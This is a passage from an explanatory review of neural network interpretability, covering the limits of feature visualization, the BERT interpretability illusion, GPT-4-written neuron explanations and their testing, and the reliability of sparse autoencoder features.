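Even a perfect method for finding a unit's strongest image would leave the problem of predicting how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They ask whether a viewer who is given the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, can predict f(x) for a new image x.

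For an image with a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 to 1, one unit could compute x and another x¹⁰. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.8, the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Someone who sees only the visualizations can't tell whether a unit's activation at that brightness is closer to its maximum or its minimum. The best compromise is a guess of about 0.45, which is off by about 0.35 for either unit.

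Always guessing the midpoint between a function's minimum and maximum gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, no rule for interpreting the extremes can guarantee a smaller error for every function. The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then climbs, while the other climbs immediately and reaches its maximum at the halfway point. The two functions differ by the whole range there, so any prediction at that point must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

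Knowing more about the function helps only in very restricted cases:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Do the extremes guarantee good predictions? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No, although the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
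| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether a value is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if that rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The functions x and x¹⁰ are both increasing and convex, so those two assumptions are not enough. Assuming a weighted sum can also fail, even with just two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The functions 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

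The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every function of a given kind, but not that the units of trained networks usually mislead people. Even the result for trained networks allows any training data, and its proof uses data chosen to produce the misleading function. Networks trained on photographs might rarely contain misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not establish how often this happens.

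The prediction experiments give a partial answer. People did better than chance with synthetic images, so the units were not as unpredictable as the theorem allows. The theorem also applies to the strongest photographs from a dataset, which helped people more, so it cannot explain why synthetic images did worse. But people's accuracy fell to near chance at the 99th percentile, much like the problem with x and x¹⁰, where knowing the maximum reveals little about how the function behaves just below it.

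If the theory applies to real units, simpler units should be easier to predict from their extremes. The researchers tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the direction of optimization turned from one step to the next. Units with less turning in the first few steps were easier for people to predict (turning and people's scores had a correlation of −0.36), but a measure of how far the whole path departed from a straight line showed no relationship with the scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

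The practical disagreement is smaller than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Olah and colleagues had already advised combining visualizations with other methods. Geirhos and colleagues consider them useful for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it, and recommend using them with dataset examples.

### Pictures of brain regions

Exploration is worthwhile only if the pictures often suggest the right hypothesis. This is hard to check for most units in a network, but neuroscientists already know roughly what many regions of the visual cortex respond to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used this knowledge to test the method on a model of the brain. TRIBE v2 takes the activations of a video model and predicts the brain activity a scanner would record. For each of seven regions, they optimized a grey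 still image to raise the predicted activity there while keeping the average elsewhere low. They repeated this from five random starts.

The images for V1 contained small edges, and those for later visual areas, up to V4, contained increasingly large and organized curves, as neuroscientists would expect. The images for a face region contained eyes, noses and mouths. Although the images were still, those for a region that responds to motion contained streaks like motion blur. The images for a region that responds to places contained only straight, mostly parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes or buildings.

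These results are encouraging, especially since the researchers used the same settings for every region. But they judged the images by eye and knew what to look for. Someone who didn't already know what the place region represents would probably not have guessed it from the lines. The researchers also replaced one of the face region's images in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced.

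The image for the face region had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing of one. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Bladon and Bent warn that anyone who uses such extreme images to infer what a region encodes may be describing quirks of the model. They also found that the image with the highest activation was not always the most recognizable face, and recommend looking at several images instead of only the highest-scoring one.

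Their study tested only a model's predictions, but Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, showed synthetic images to people in a scanner. They used a model built on Inception-V3, a successor to Inception-V1, and optimized images for five brain regions. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and in one region for the other. When they optimized images using data from four people and showed the images to four others, three regions responded significantly more to their own images.

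If the images had worked only through quirks of the model, they should not have had this effect on real brains, so this is good evidence that synthetic images can carry information about what a region responds to. However, Shinkle and Lescroart compared the images with each other, not with photographs, and did not test which features caused the responses. Each region also combines the activity of many neurons, so the images could accurately show what the region responds to without showing much about any single neuron in it.

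## Do the strongest real examples give a neuron's meaning?

Real examples avoid the main problem with synthetic images because the network processes them normally. Photographs also did better in the prediction tests. But a search for the strongest examples can only return what the dataset contains. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter in BERT, a language model from 2018.

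The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these datasets would probably have taken its pattern to be the neuron's meaning.

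### One neuron in four collections of text

To check whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's 768 final activations at the marker that opens every input. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the sentence. In this study, a "neuron" is one of the numbers, and a random direction is a random weighted sum of all of them.

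Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were the ten that most strongly activated some neuron or direction, or ten chosen at random.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
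| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top ten examples is poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent anything. In Network Dissection, by contrast, random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did.

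One of the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could use the 768 numbers to identify which collection most sentences came from, so the strongest sentences in each collection come from different regions of BERT's activation space.

That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The researchers attribute them mainly to "local semantic coherence". BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction means nothing. The researchers measured how closely the top sentences resembled each other compared with their nearest neighbours. This score averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). The difference fits their explanation but doesn't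 show how much of each pattern comes from local semantic coherence.

The last cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10%.

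Some directions did keep a meaning across the collections. The researchers sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common words or symbols appeared in each. The frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. Chance alone would give 1.7% in one collection and far less in all four. The words that changed most consistently were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", so these directions may reflect grammar or style more than topics. This evidence came from sentences at every level of activation. The top ten sentences might not have revealed it, because sentences that share one concept often share others.

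The study is good evidence that a dataset can suggest the wrong meaning for a neuron, but it doesn't establish how often this happens to units inside other models. Its neurons are coordinates of a sentence summary, and the researchers checked earlier layers only informally. The sample was also small, with 25 sets of sentences spread over the four collections, so the average of 2.5 patterns may come from fewer than 25 neurons.

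### Explanations written by GPT-4

Reading top examples by hand is slow, and two years later Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated it. They applied OpenAI's model GPT-4 to all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron strongly. Each token (a word or part of a word) appears with its activation.
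2. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
3. Using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation for each token in a set of texts. The researchers call this simulation.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Most explanations scored poorly, but those for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, each explanation covered "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". Most of these neurons were not very interesting.

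The developers acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that some neurons may be too complicated for a short description or may represent something people have no word for. An explanation also covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron then affects the model. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Because explanations describe correlations, even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar texts.

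Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best explanations, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether those passages fitted the explanation.

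On average, a neuron activated for 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher GPT-4 score was not associated with better results (correlation −0.1).

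This test is strict, because any activation above zero counts as a response. The explanations still did far better than randomly assigned ones, which scored zero on a measure that combines the two percentages. So the original explanations evidently contain information about the neurons, even though they are unreliable as definitions.

The high GPT-4 scores are easier to understand given how they were calculated. According to Huang and colleagues, each score used ten texts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the chance is

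1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The explanation could therefore get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers reran prompts like this one, replacing a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs and locations, and replaced the activations of groups of neurons as well as single ones.

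Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as rarely as random neurons did, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. No single neuron was enough to change an answer in the expected way, partly because the model spreads information over hundreds of neurons. OpenAI had also never claimed that its explanations described effects on output. But when the researchers chose neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept, the answers changed far more often. So the model did contain neurons with the expected effects, and the explanations mostly failed to identify them.

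### Using more than the strongest activations

Later methods try to cover more of a neuron's behaviour. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, returned to image networks and judged each explanation against all the images in a dataset. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation for image x, and let c(x) be the probability that the image contains the concept named in the explanation. They calculate

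ρ = average of (a(x) − μₐ)(c(x) − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity. An explanation loses points if the neuron is silent on many images that contain the concept, or active on many that don't.

Having people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample would often contain no examples of a rare concept, so the researchers mostly showed people images where both the activation and a model's estimate for the concept were far from average. They weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Together with a better way of combining unreliable ratings, this cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best explanations described a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. An explanation can score well while missing some weak activations, because a correlation gives the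 most weight to extreme values.

Other methods split a neuron's activity into several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the texts that activate a neuron by meaning, then revises its explanations by checking them against the neuron's activations. *DUNE* (2026) divides neurons in a small Gemma model into more specific subunits. One of these neurons had an automated interpretability score of 0.93 even though it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning.

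Some neurons that look polysemantic may just detect a word with several senses. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 67.3% of GPT-2 neurons that detect a particular word form do not distinguish its senses.

The same paper also tested how removing groups of 142 neurons affected a model's output, using perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less well. Removing neurons selective for one sense of a set of words raised perplexity by 2.62 on texts with that sense, but by only 0.10 on texts with the other sense. Removing neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on texts with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on texts with the first. This second result is less convincing because removing random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, although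 that change was a decrease.

### From neurons to learned features

If single neurons often mix meanings, perhaps researchers should study something else. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues developed the superposition hypothesis further. They proposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features:

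| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Song titles | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Recipes | −1 | 0 |

These three directions are 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer can multiply each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row and add the results. If only song titles are present, this gives 1 for song titles and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative values to zero removes the other two. If song titles and dates are present together, the neurons' activations are (1, 0), and each of the two features is measured at only half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero, so the arrangement works only when features rarely occur together.

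Neuron 1 responds equally to song titles and dates, so its top examples would contain both. In a dataset without dates, its top examples would all be song titles. Superposition could therefore make a neuron's top examples differ between datasets, as they did in BERT, although Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test this.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two neurons can represent two features in orthogonal directions, but if those directions are diagonal, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), Neuron 1 responds to both features.

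A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features' directions from the activations. In the version that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe, it takes a layer's activations x and calculates a value for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, which is learned in training along with wᵢ, b and cᵢ. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most feature values at zero, either by penalizing their sum or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could in principle learn the three directions and give song titles and dates separate features.

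Bricken and colleagues, among others, reported in 2023 that this method could separate coherent concepts in language models, and many researchers moved from neurons to learned features. But they still had to work out what each feature represented. Researchers usually do this by looking for a pattern in the examples that activate the feature most strongly, according to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a pipeline much like OpenAI's. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label, and another uses the label to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

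The old problems can therefore return. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test texts would probably contain neither, so testing on it would not show that a label covering only one of them is incomplete. In their tests of hundreds of autoencoders, the features that contributed most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An average over all features hides this because it gives rarely used features equal weight.

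### Features that fail to activate

Even a coherent set of top examples doesn't show which similar texts fail to activate a feature. A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests might not activate on most harmful requests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, including its top ten, and asked for ten new texts like them. They define the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no written label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

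They tested 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. These were a small minority of the features tested, although the paper says that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

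These failures do not seem to come from bad imitations. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, training can favour leaving the mathematics feature inactive when the algebra feature is active, because fewer features are then active. The label "mathematics" would then fit all of the mathematics feature's top examples but wrongly imply that the feature also activates on algebra.

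Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when their examples were shortened, which removed 79% of features at the largest size. The new texts also resemble examples the researchers already had, so the test can't find unrelated texts that activate a feature.

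### Features that change between training runs

Unlike neurons, which are part of the model, the features an autoencoder learns depend on how researchers trained it. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, only about 30% of the features recurred.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found in five models that the features that mattered most to the model's predictions were less likely to recur across runs than features overall. They removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much the predictions got worse. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

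They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation in a layer lie along one direction. In each training run, a different group of features combines to reconstruct that direction, and their other components cancel out. Removing one feature from the group disrupts this cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature looks important. A feature's effect on the output can therefore be as misleading as its top examples.

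When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, recurrence stayed between 44% and 68%. Even an accurate label for a feature that did not recur may therefore describe something that another autoencoder would divide up differently. However, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of features from different runs largely span the same space even when the individual features do not match, and that the stable features carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions.
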